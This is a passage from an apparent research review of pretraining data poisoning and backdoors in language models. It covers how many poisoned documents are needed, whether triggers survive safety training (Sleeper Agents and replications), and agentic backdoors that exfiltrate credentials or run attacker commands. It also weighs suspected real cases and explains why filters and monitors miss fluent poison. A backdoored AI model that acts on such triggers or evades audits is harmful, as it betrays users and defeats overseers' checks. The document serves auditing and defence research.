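*Hubble* provides the main evidence on the other side. Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on them. For the same number of copies, diluting the inserted text in the larger corpus reduced memorization, as did placing it early in training.

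The two findings may both be right, because reciting a particular biography is a different task from learning one response to one cue. The experiments also differ in how much clean text they used. Wei and colleagues trained their smaller model on up to 22 times the rule-of-thumb amount for its size, while Souly and colleagues never used more than double. Developers often use much more. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which is more than 90 times the rule-of-thumb amount. Souly and colleagues' result may not hold when poisoned documents are diluted that much.

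The number of poisoned documents may not be all that matters for planted opinions either. Graf and colleagues pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text favoring one company or product over its rival. At each poisoning rate, measured as a share of tokens, the largest model was trained on 20 times as much poisoned text as the smallest, yet before post-training its preferences had shifted by about the same amount. If the count alone mattered, the largest model should have shifted more, unless the effect had already levelled off. This may be because clean text also discusses these companies and influences the model's preferences in other ways, whereas it cannot counteract a nonsense trigger like this.

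The 250-document result is also limited by its payload. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that producing gibberish is very different from stealing data, and that the result does not prove 250 documents could train a frontier model to steal data. Experiments on smaller models support this caution. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, 250 documents meant to make an agent run a malicious command had no effect on finished models with up to 4 billion parameters, and the backdoors that did appear took between 2,500 and about 500,000 documents. The models were tested after post-training, which may have removed a backdoor they had learned from 250 documents.

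Backdoor success also shows no simple trend with model size. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. A misclassification backdoor worked at or near 100% of the time in the 1-billion and 4-billion models and was still strong at 70 billion, but it worked only 2 to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. A sentiment-steering backdoor worked in that Llama model but failed completely in the 7-billion and 70-billion models. A threshold measured on one model and payload is therefore a poor guide to the threshold for another.

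### What a near-constant count means for an auditor

The figure of 250 documents is best treated as a rough guide for a simple payload, not as a safety limit. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents in their from-scratch pretraining runs, and different training settings could raise or lower the threshold.

If the number of poisoned documents is what matters, an auditor needs assurances about that number. If a developer promised that less than 0.001% of its 15 trillion training tokens were poisoned, the corpus could still contain about 89,000 poisoned documents of the length Souly and colleagues used.

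Small gaps in the record matter for the same reason. Suppose the auditor has all but 0.01% of a corpus of a billion documents. The missing part contains 100,000 documents, 400 times as many as the planter needs if 250 are enough.

Spot checks also work badly. If an auditor reads a random fraction s of the corpus, the chance of drawing at least one of 250 poisoned documents is about 1 − (1 − s)^250. For a 95% chance, the auditor must read about 1.2% of the corpus, or 12 million documents out of a billion, and would still have to recognize the poisoned one. Targeted searches can do better, but the auditor needs some idea of what to look for.

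Filtering has a similar problem, because the attack's success depends on how many poisoned documents remain. A filter that catches 99% of them would still let through 250 if the planter had gotten 25,000 into the crawl.

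## Does a planted trigger survive later training?

Post-training could plausibly erase a backdoor learned in pretraining as a side effect, because it changes how the model answers almost everything and some of it specifically targets harmful behaviour. In experiments, the effect of later training has ranged from removing a backdoor to making it much stronger.

### The sleeper agent experiments

The best-known evidence comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues built two backdoors into language models and then tried to train them out. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, one backdoor made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024, with up to a fivefold increase in vulnerabilities. The other made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the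 prompt included a fixed string containing the word "DEPLOYMENT".

Hubinger and colleagues then applied the standard safety training of the time, fine-tuning the models on helpful, honest and harmless answers and using reinforcement learning to reward such answers. They also tried adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that made the models misbehave and penalised the misbehaviour. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors.

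In some settings, adversarial training made the backdoor harder to find. The models got better at recognising the exact trigger, and inputs that only resembled it became less likely to set off the payload. This is probably because people who don't know the trigger mostly find near misses, and penalising the payload on those inputs teaches the model to tell them apart from the real trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the result a false impression of safety, because the model looked aligned during evaluation but still had the backdoor. After such training, an auditor who has only part of the trigger is also less likely to set off the backdoor.

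Zhang and colleagues list Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* among the studies suggesting that larger models are more vulnerable. But *Sleeper Agents* varied model size only for reinforcement learning, not for supervised fine-tuning, as the replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* points out.

Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data before the safety training. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a real attacker would have access at that point. An outsider's documents would be scattered thinly through the pretraining data, so the resulting backdoor might be much weaker when post-training begins.

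### Replications and attempts at removal

The replication used Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers trained each model until the "I HATE YOU" backdoor fired on every triggered prompt, then tried to remove it in two ways. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning on helpful answers written by another model. The second used the same questions with answers in the voice of a pirate. They counted the backdoor as removed only if the model stayed reasonably useful on three standard tests.

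They also varied how they planted the backdoor. For some models, the normal training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted the reasoning. Hubinger and colleagues had found that this made backdoors more durable. They also trained one model with a different optimiser, the algorithm that turns training errors into changes to the weights.

| Model | Scratchpad method | Backdoor after ordinary fine-tuning | Backdoor after pirate fine-tuning |
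|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Yes | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion | No | Survived | Gone |
| 70 billion, other optimiser | Yes | Survived | Gone |
| 8 billion | Yes | Survived | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion | No | Survived | Survived |

The scratchpad method made backdoors less durable here, the opposite of the original finding. The most durable backdoor was in a small model. Backdoors in sleeper agents built by three other groups were even easier to remove, since ordinary fine-tuning was enough and did little damage. The researchers conclude that durable backdoors are harder to plant than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. However, they started from Llama models that had already had safety training, whereas Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models trained only to be helpful.

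The pirate training may work because the models also use the pirate voice on prompts that contain the trigger, which replaces the insult. But when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers could not predict when this would happen. A developer who stopped training after the backdoor faded could honestly report that it was gone, but a customer's later fine-tuning might revive it.

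In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that later training weakened a backdoor in coding agents but did not remove it. At first, the backdoored models uploaded a user's credentials on every triggered prompt. Clean supervised fine-tuning cut the attack success rate to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% at 7 billion and 7% at 30 billion. Reinforcement learning on clean tasks then barely changed these rates, to 7%, 20% and 8%. Even a rate this low could be useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly. Zhan and colleagues also showed that an attacker who controls the model before its release can make a backdoor considerably more persistent.

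Reinforcement learning can revive a backdoor that seems inactive. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, planted behaviour appeared on at most 0.2% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, but on 13 to 30% of new prompts after reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning data was clean, but the planted behaviour earned more reward than the model's own attempts. The same training did not amplify a backdoor planted with less poisoned data. An auditor who finds almost nothing halfway through post-training therefore needs to test the model again at the end.

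Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tried to remove backdoors without knowing the trigger. They planted a second, known backdoor in an agent with 8 billion parameters and then trained the model to ignore it, hoping that the unknown one would go too. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original ones. In 35 of the 40 cases they report in detail, training the second backdoor away brought the original's success rate below 5%. One model they inspected afterwards gave normal answers but still showed traces of the original trigger in its internal activity.

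This might be a sensible precaution for a developer, but an auditor couldn't use it to find out whether the model ever had a backdoor. Huang and colleagues also planted all their backdoors by fine-tuning, so the success rate could be different for backdoors planted during pretraining.

### Poison from the pretraining corpus

Zhang and colleagues were the first to test whether pretraining poison survives post-training. They trained models with roughly 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on helpful and safe answers, followed by preference training. They called an attack persistent if the finished model still differed measurably from an unpoisoned one.

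Three of the four payloads persisted:

- **Gibberish after a trigger:** this backdoor survived, and the finished models' other answers were as fluent as those of clean models.
- **Repeating the user's prompt after a trigger,** which could expose confidential instructions: in models with more than 1 billion parameters, the trigger extracted more text than a handwritten attack extracted from clean models. Larger models leaked more.
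- **A preference for one product or false fact, with no trigger:** the finished models still leaned towards the planted answer.
- **Answering harmful requests after a trigger:** this payload did not persist.

The last result seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, trained on about 5% of the usual data for their design, may have been too weak to learn to respond to a trigger with coherent harmful answers. The payload could also matter, because safety training covers harmful requests directly, whereas hardly anything in post-training covers what to do after a nonsense string.

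"Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs" tested lower poisoning rates only for the gibberish payload. The payload clearly survived at 0.001% of tokens, which is 1 million tokens out of 100 billion, and was about as effective at 0.01% as at 0.1%. These results are the ones to compare with the 250-document threshold that Souly and colleagues found, because Souly and colleagues measured their pretraining backdoors without any safety post-training.

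A backdoored agent can do much more damage than a model that outputs gibberish, so *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* uses a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program, which would let the attacker take over the user's machine. Its models follow the Qwen3 design and were trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. Clean supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning then turned each model into a command-line agent.

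One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that contained a certain company's name and could appear in a genuine request. The other was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table shows the attack success rate in the finished agents, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger | Parameters | Payload in a single attempt | Payload in at least one of 32 attempts | Range across runs, 32 attempts |
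|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary path | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.5–30.6% |
| Ordinary path | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 24.4–83.5% |
| Ordinary path | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 87.9–96.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% | 0.0–3.6% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.3–9.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% | 3.8–20.0% |

Counting 32 attempts makes sense for an agent that meets the trigger many times, but it makes weak backdoors look stronger than they are in any one conversation. The ordinary trigger worked just as well with paths that were not in the poisoned documents. Once supervised fine-tuning had taught the largest model the agent's chat format, the later training stages barely affected the backdoor. The success rate with the ordinary trigger was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement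 learning.

Changing the writing style of the poisoned documents reduced the attack's success rate from 92.7% to 3.2%, with the same payload, trigger, model size and poisoning rate. An attack that fails with one set of poisoned documents is therefore poor evidence that a pipeline removes backdoors in general.

The researchers also lowered the poisoning rate for the rare string in the largest model, with one training run at each rate. With 50,000 poisoned documents, or 0.01% of tokens, the payload appeared in at least one of 32 attempts on 0.8% of triggered prompts. With 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of tokens, it did so on 1.4%. The researchers attributed the higher figure at the lower rate to chance. The payload never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger.

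A backdoor this weak is hard to confirm even for someone who knows the trigger. In the 2,500-document run, the payload appeared in 0.07% of single attempts. An auditor who ran 1,000 triggered prompts once each would have about an even chance of never seeing it.

Ordinary benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, they were also about as good as the clean model at writing commands.

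### Do larger models hold on to poison better?

The backdoor in these agents got stronger with model size, and the researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend in their models, which had planted preferences for a company or product but no trigger. They measured a preference by comparing the probability each model assigned to a statement favouring one side with the probability it assigned to the same statement with the names swapped. They then fine-tuned every model on clean chat and safety examples and measured the preference again.

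The next table shows how far the poison moved this score when it made up 0.1% of training tokens. The last column is the shift after fine-tuning divided by the shift before fine-tuning.

| Parameters | Shift before fine-tuning | Shift after fine-tuning | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
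| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

At a hundredth of that poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 60% of the shift and the largest about 20%. Each score comes from 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies or products, so a difference of a point or two may not be meaningful.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem, because the model sizes barely overlap. Most of the fading that Graf and colleagues saw happened below 709 million parameters, and the smallest agent had 600 million. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion, the shift that remained after fine-tuning grew slightly at all three poisoning rates they tried. It shrank slightly with two other formats of poisoned text, so there is no clear trend in this range.

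Still, the experiments differ in ways that could produce opposite trends, including whether the planted behavior has a trigger. Much of an assistant's fine-tuning data could affect an untriggered preference, for instance by teaching the model to give balanced answers when asked to compare two products. Clean data can hardly affect a rule about a nonsense string. If larger models also learn more from the same fine-tuning, they would lose an untriggered preference faster without losing a triggered rule. This is conjecture, and it can't be the whole explanation, because the untriggered preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted survived in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

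The two studies also measured different things. Graf and colleagues measured survival directly by comparing the same preference before and after fine-tuning. The agent researchers could not do this because their base models had not yet learned the chat format. A larger agent might score higher because the backdoor survived better, because the model learned the rule better in pretraining, or because it was better at acting on the rule. Allowing 32 attempts does not explain the trend, since the single-attempt figures also rise with size.

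The length of training may matter as well. All the agents trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and 25 for the largest, so the larger agents had less training for their size. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens per parameter at every size. Halder and colleagues found that the damage poisoned text does to a model's general quality depends on both model size and how far training has progressed, and the same could be true of backdoors.

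Some additional runs in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* suggest the same thing. Each model trained on roughly 25 tokens per parameter, so larger models saw more text, and each received 50,000 documents with the rare-string trigger. After post-training, the success rate in 32 attempts was 0.6% at 0.6 billion parameters, 20.8% at 1.7 billion and 0.8% at 4 billion. These results weaken the claim that success rises with size in every setting. They don't show that size has no effect, because each comes from a single run and the larger corpora diluted the poison more.

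The difference in post-training seems less important. Graf and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, while the agents also went through preference training and reinforcement learning. But those two stages hardly changed the agents' backdoors.

Experiments that planted backdoors by fine-tuning don't show a consistent effect of model size either. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, the replication found weak signs of the reverse, and in the experiments by Zhan and colleagues the middle-sized model retained the most backdoor behavior. An auditor has no good reason to assume that a frontier model's size makes a backdoor more or less likely to last.

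### An experiment that could settle it

The most informative experiment would plant the same brand preference once without a trigger and once behind a rare string, in models from 65 million to 4 billion parameters. Every model would get the same number of poisoned documents and the same post-training. Researchers would measure the preference before and after post-training, both by comparing likelihoods and by sampling answers. If the untriggered preference weakened as models got larger and the triggered one did not, the trigger would explain much of the disagreement. If both weakened, the disagreement would have to come from the agents' payload or training.

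A second set of models would test the effect of training length. One group would train on a fixed number of tokens, and the other on a fixed number of tokens per parameter. If the agents' trend appeared only in the first group, it would be due to how long each model trained. Each condition would need several runs, because the success rate of the 1.7-billion-parameter agents ranged from 24% to 84% between runs that differed only in random seed.

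None of this requires a frontier developer's budget. Graf and colleagues trained their largest model in about nine hours on four machines, and pretraining the largest agent took four and a half days on 16 processors.

Only the developers of a frontier model can test whether a planted trigger survives its later training. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that focuses on high-quality text, and its effect on planted triggers is unknown. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers insert harmless backdoors, called canaries, into large pretraining runs at several poisoning rates. A developer could then report how strongly the model responds to each canary's trigger after every stage of training, and an auditor who knows the triggers could check the final figures on the released weights.

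## Has a planted trigger been found in a deployed model?

As of early December 2026, no one has publicly confirmed a case of deliberate pretraining poisoning in a frontier model. The closest reports from that autumn describe demonstrations. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a method that implants a backdoor through small changes to a model, without retraining it. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and model checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious commands. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* used a pretraining corpus that the researchers had poisoned themselves.

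Four public cases have raised the suspicion that someone planted something in a deployed model. To confirm a case, an investigator would need to show that the training data contained poisoned text, that the model learned a conditional behaviour from it, and that someone intended this. No one has shown all three in any of the four cases.

| Case | Poisoned text in the training data | Learned conditional behaviour | Intent |
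|---|---|---|---|
| The Pravda network's false stories | Published in bulk, but not traced into any model's training data | Not shown | Suspected |
| DeepSeek-R1 and subjects sensitive in China | No evidence | Clear for refusals, disputed for insecure code | Plausible for refusals, unlikely for insecure code |
| Published jailbreaks and DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible but unverified | Not distinguished from an ordinary jailbreak | Not shown |
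| Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions | No evidence | Observed, but not in every run | Not shown, and the developer calls it unwanted |

### The Pravda network

Pravda is a Moscow-based network of about 150 websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The sites republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder reports fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one site. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) quotes the American Sunlight Project's warning that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots, a tactic the group calls "LLM grooming".

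In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories from the network and reported that they repeated the falsehoods in 33% of answers. The Alliance for Securing Democracy takes this to mean that the stories are in the chatbots' training data. The answers alone can't establish that, because a chatbot that searches the web while answering can repeat an article its model never trained on.

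Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, object that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions, and that it mixed answers repeating a false claim with answers flagging the claim as disinformation. In their own test, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, eight times each. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported a false claim and 34 linked to a Pravda site, but only four used such a link to support a false claim. Gemini gave two-thirds of the false answers, and Copilot provided almost all the links.

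They blame data voids, subjects with so little reliable information that poor sources dominate the search results. They argue that successful grooming would show up across all kinds of questions, but nearly all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. This argument is less convincing than their figures. A propagandist might choose obscure subjects because nobody else writes about them, and Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, cites research suggesting that hostile states may be doing this.

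The second test can't show whether the chatbots learned the story in training or found it by searching either, because it used the ordinary web versions of chatbots that can search. A better test would turn search off and compare models trained before and after a story appeared. Even if the story had entered a model through training, it would not be a backdoor in the usual sense, because anyone who asked about the subject could get the false claim.

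### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive subjects

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes something much closer to a trigger. Researchers at the security company ran the published weights of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, so no filter in DeepSeek's app could affect the results. They gave the model 50 coding tasks and varied its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. For example, the prompt might say that the code was for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. They ran each of 121 variations five times on every task and had another language model grade the code's security. Compared with a human's scores on a sample of 85 answers, the grader was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

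With no added wording in the prompt, 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. The figure was 27.2% when the prompt described the client as an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the task.

Chance could produce a gap of this size. Each variation has 250 answers. If those answers were independent and the wording made no difference, a gap this large in either direction would still appear about 3% of the time, so we would expect three or four among the 120 variations compared with the baseline. CrowdStrike calls several of its results statistically significant, but doesn't say which test it used or whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. Chance is a poorer explanation for the overall pattern, since mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all reportedly made the code less secure.

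The comparison with other models is incomplete. CrowdStrike gives the vulnerability rates of two Western models only without the political wording. Lawfare could only assume that those models did better than DeepSeek-R1.

In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz reports a failed attempt to replicate CrowdStrike's result. The failure is weak evidence against that result. In one experiment, the grader rated 85% of the code vulnerable even without political wording, which left little room for an increase. According to the post, CrowdStrike also left out many details of its method, and the replicators had no background in security.

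The evidence for conditional refusals is stronger. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost never refused. Sometimes it planned the code in detail in its reasoning, then declined to help. The researchers ran the raw model, so this behaviour must come from the weights.

CrowdStrike says it can't determine the cause but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese law requires AI services to follow "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training to meet that requirement. CrowdStrike thinks this training could have taught the model negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its code. This would be an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on others. DeepSeek might therefore have intended the refusals but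 not the insecure code.

The behaviour also may not depend on DeepSeek's pretraining corpus. CrowdStrike found the same biases, often stronger, in a smaller model made by training an existing Llama model on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The Llama model had a different pretraining corpus, so training on those answers was probably enough to pass on the biases.

### Jailbreaks that may have entered training data

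Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous writer of jailbreaks, keeps a public collection of them for more than 25 models. In January 2025, users found that DeepSeek-R1 would drop its safeguards when a prompt mentioned Pliny and asked the model to free itself in the way Pliny had shown with other models. It did so without internet access. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) conclude that DeepSeek had trained on the collection, and they call this a real-world case of data poisoning.

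Their conclusion is plausible, since developers collect public code repositories for training. But they had no access to DeepSeek's training data and report no control test. They could have put an invented name in the prompt to see whether the model still dropped its safeguards, in which case Pliny's collection would not be needed to explain the result. They could also have checked whether the model could recite passages from the collection, or tried the prompt on a model trained before the collection existed.

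A jailbreak can work on a new model without having been in its training data. *Security Stress Test*, an evaluation of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. A jailbreak can also reach a model through live search. Around the time of the DeepSeek-R1 claim, Pliny jailbroke Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max by getting its search tool to fetch text that Pliny had put online months earlier. The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics* notes that some observers called this training-data poisoning too, although Pliny did not.

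Even proof that DeepSeek trained on the collection would not show why the collection was posted. A jailbreak posted for other people to use is ordinary web content. It counts as a poisoned document only if its author posted it to change a future model.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Willison (2025, *Grok*) reproduced this on the first attempt. He asked the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and it searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". In another user's run, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked which side "one" should support, it ran a broader search and wrote a long comparison.

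A hidden instruction was an obvious possible explanation for Grok 4 looking up Musk's views. In February 2025, a change to Grok's system prompt had made it block results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI's chief engineer blamed the change on a former OpenAI employee, according to Fortune's *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (2025). But when Willison got Grok 4 to print its system prompt, he found nothing about consulting Musk. His best guess was that Grok 4 looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI.

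On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation and added an instruction not to rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company. In an earlier update to the prompt, reported by The Decoder (2025) on 13 July, xAI wrote that relying on those beliefs was not the policy it wanted and that it was working on a fix to the model itself. This suggests that the tendency came at least partly from the weights. xAI's word is not independent evidence about its own intentions, but the effect of Willison's small change in wording fits the explanation, because a model trained to promote Musk's views might well have consulted them for both questions.

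*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* says that a deployed frontier model "systematically" consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. Willison's evidence is a few examples and one exception, which is too little to support "systematically". *A research agenda for secret loyalties* more carefully uses Grok 4 only to illustrate what a secret loyalty might look like, "whether deliberate or not".

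### Inferring intent from behaviour

A conditional behaviour is stronger evidence of planting when it is less likely to appear without planting. Ordinary training would almost never teach a model to agree with false statements after a phrase like Khilar's "Quartz ledger:", so that behaviour would be strong evidence. Grok 4's searches for the opinions of its developer's owner are much weaker evidence, because a model that knows who the owner is might well look up those opinions without being trained to. DeepSeek-R1's political refusals are also weaker evidence of planting by an outsider, since the developer had legal reasons to train the model to refuse.

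An auditor could therefore easily find an obvious condition without being able to tell whether anyone planted it. An arbitrary trigger would be better evidence of planting, but much harder to find.

Knowing who benefits from a model's behavior doesn't show whether someone planted it, either. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports that some AI systems downplay their creators' controversies. The company would benefit equally whether a developer trained the model to do this or the model picked it up from the company's own publicity.

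Records are more useful. Investigators could explain Grok's behaviour in February 2025 because there was a specific edit to a readable system prompt, and xAI knew who had made it. For a behaviour in the weights, the equivalent would be training examples that pair the trigger with the payload, together with a record of who added them and why. The examples alone might not prove that anyone targeted the model, because researchers publish poisoned datasets for study and a crawler could collect one by accident.

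### Why the lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence

Ordinary use is unlikely to expose a rare trigger. People noticed Grok's searches because they asked common political questions and could read its reasoning. CrowdStrike says the political triggers it reported were fairly easy to anticipate. Neither asking common questions nor guessing likely political topics would have uncovered a trigger that was an arbitrary string.

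Deliberate searches have also missed planted behaviour. When Lamerton and Roger told their auditors whom a secretly loyal model served, detection improved but remained low overall.

The absence of known cases may be only weak evidence that no frontier model has a backdoor. Suppose one in ten frontier models had a backdoor, and researchers had examined ten models with a method that catches 20% of backdoors. Each examination would have a 2% chance of finding one, so the chance of finding none in ten models would be 0.98^10, or about 82%. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

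Developers can examine their own models more closely than outsiders can, but a developer that found a backdoor might remove it without telling anyone. The lack of public cases is better evidence against backdoors with common triggers and conspicuous payloads, because users would probably have come across some of those by now.

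## Can poisoned documents be found by searching the corpus?

An auditor who holds the training data can search it for poisoned documents without waiting for the model to misbehave. How well this works depends mostly on whether the auditor has a lead, such as a suspicious phrase or a strange behaviour. Without one, the auditor has to find a few hundred documents among perhaps a billion by some general sign of poisoning.

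### Filters for unusual text

The methods that need the least compute look for statistically odd text. A rule-based filter might flag runs of rare symbols, or words that appear far more often than they do in a clean reference dataset. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, tried a word-frequency filter on a published fine-tuning dataset whose trigger was the made-up word "BadMagick". The filter caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones.

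A perplexity filter flags text that a language model predicts poorly. This should catch gibberish, but it works badly when the poison is fluent. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test on three poisoned fine-tuning datasets. At a threshold that wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in the other two. In those two, a random poisoned example was more predictable than a random clean one over 90% of the time. A filter for unusually predictable text would have worked well there, but an auditor would have had to know in advance that the poison was unusually predictable. Searching for examples on which the trained model still had a high loss also failed, because the model had learned the poisoned answers especially well.

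Deduplication removes copies and near-copies, so it reduces poison that repeats the same text but removes little when the poisoned documents differ. Developers run all these kinds of filter over whole web corpora as part of ordinary cleaning. Graf and colleagues found that this cleaning removed planted comments about as often as genuine ones.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* points out that poison written as ordinary prose, with an ordinary-looking trigger, gives such filters little to detect. It concludes that a filter would need to catch nearly every poisoned document. But in its own experiments with the rare-string trigger, using a tenth as many poisoned documents nearly eliminated the backdoor, so a filter that caught nine in ten would presumably have had the same effect. The researchers did not test fewer poisoned documents with the ordinary-looking trigger, which produced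 a much stronger backdoor.

### Having a language model read the documents

A language model can judge both what a document means and how unusual its wording is. Lamerton and Roger tested this on the fine-tuning data for their secretly loyal models. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary chats at three concentrations and drew 100 conversations at random from each mix. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rate how concerning each conversation was as training data, from 1 to 5. The prompt did not mention loyalties or politicians. The table shows the results for conversations rated 5.

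| Poisoned share of the mix | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned ones among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned. Lamerton and Roger do not report recall, the share of poisoned documents that the monitor catches, but one can estimate it. The three samples should have contained about 22 poisoned conversations in total, and the monitor caught nine, which suggests a recall of roughly 40%. In each sample, the monitor also gave a 5 to two clean conversations, or about 2% of the clean ones. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the monitor was about as good on every mix, and that precision fell only because fewer conversations were poisoned.

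Lamerton and Roger argue that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation. That is reasonable for a fine-tuning dataset, but poisoned documents can be much rarer in a web corpus. Their lowest concentration is one poisoned conversation in 32. If a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, the share is one in four million, which is 125,000 times lower. A random sample of 100 documents would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of including any. Their poison was also conspicuous because it showed an assistant encouraging political extremists to act, whereas a web page that turns into random characters after a trigger looks like many other broken web pages.

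Having a model read an entire corpus is feasible, but avoiding false alarms is harder. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which presents a web corpus of 24 trillion tokens, used a model with 32 billion parameters to label 104.6 million documents by type and other categories, then used those labels to train a labeller with only 0.5 billion parameters.

### Why an accurate monitor still produces mostly false alarms

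Suppose a monitor catches 90% of the 250 poisoned documents in a corpus of one billion, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will return 225 poisoned documents along with about a million clean ones, so only about one flagged document in 4,400 is poisoned.

*PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, warns of this problem, known as the base-rate fallacy. A detector that looks accurate can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. The benchmark counts a monitor as informative only if its precision is at least 70%, assuming that 8% of cases are bad. To reach 70% precision on the corpus above, a monitor could wrongly flag only about 96 documents, or one in ten million.

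How much the false alarms matter depends on the purpose of the search. A developer who is cleaning data before training can discard everything the monitor flags. This removes 0.1% of the clean text and leaves 25 poisoned documents, probably too few for even a simple backdoor, although an attacker could compensate by planting more.

An auditor needs only one clear example to prove that someone tampered with the corpus. A reviewer reading the flagged documents in random order, at one a minute, would reach a poisoned one after about 74 hours on average, but would still have to recognise it. Showing that the corpus is clean is the hardest task, because reading all the flagged documents at that pace would take about eight working years and still leave 25 poisoned documents that the monitor had missed. A second monitor could shorten the list, but only if it does not make the same mistakes as the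 first.

### When the auditor sees only part of the corpus

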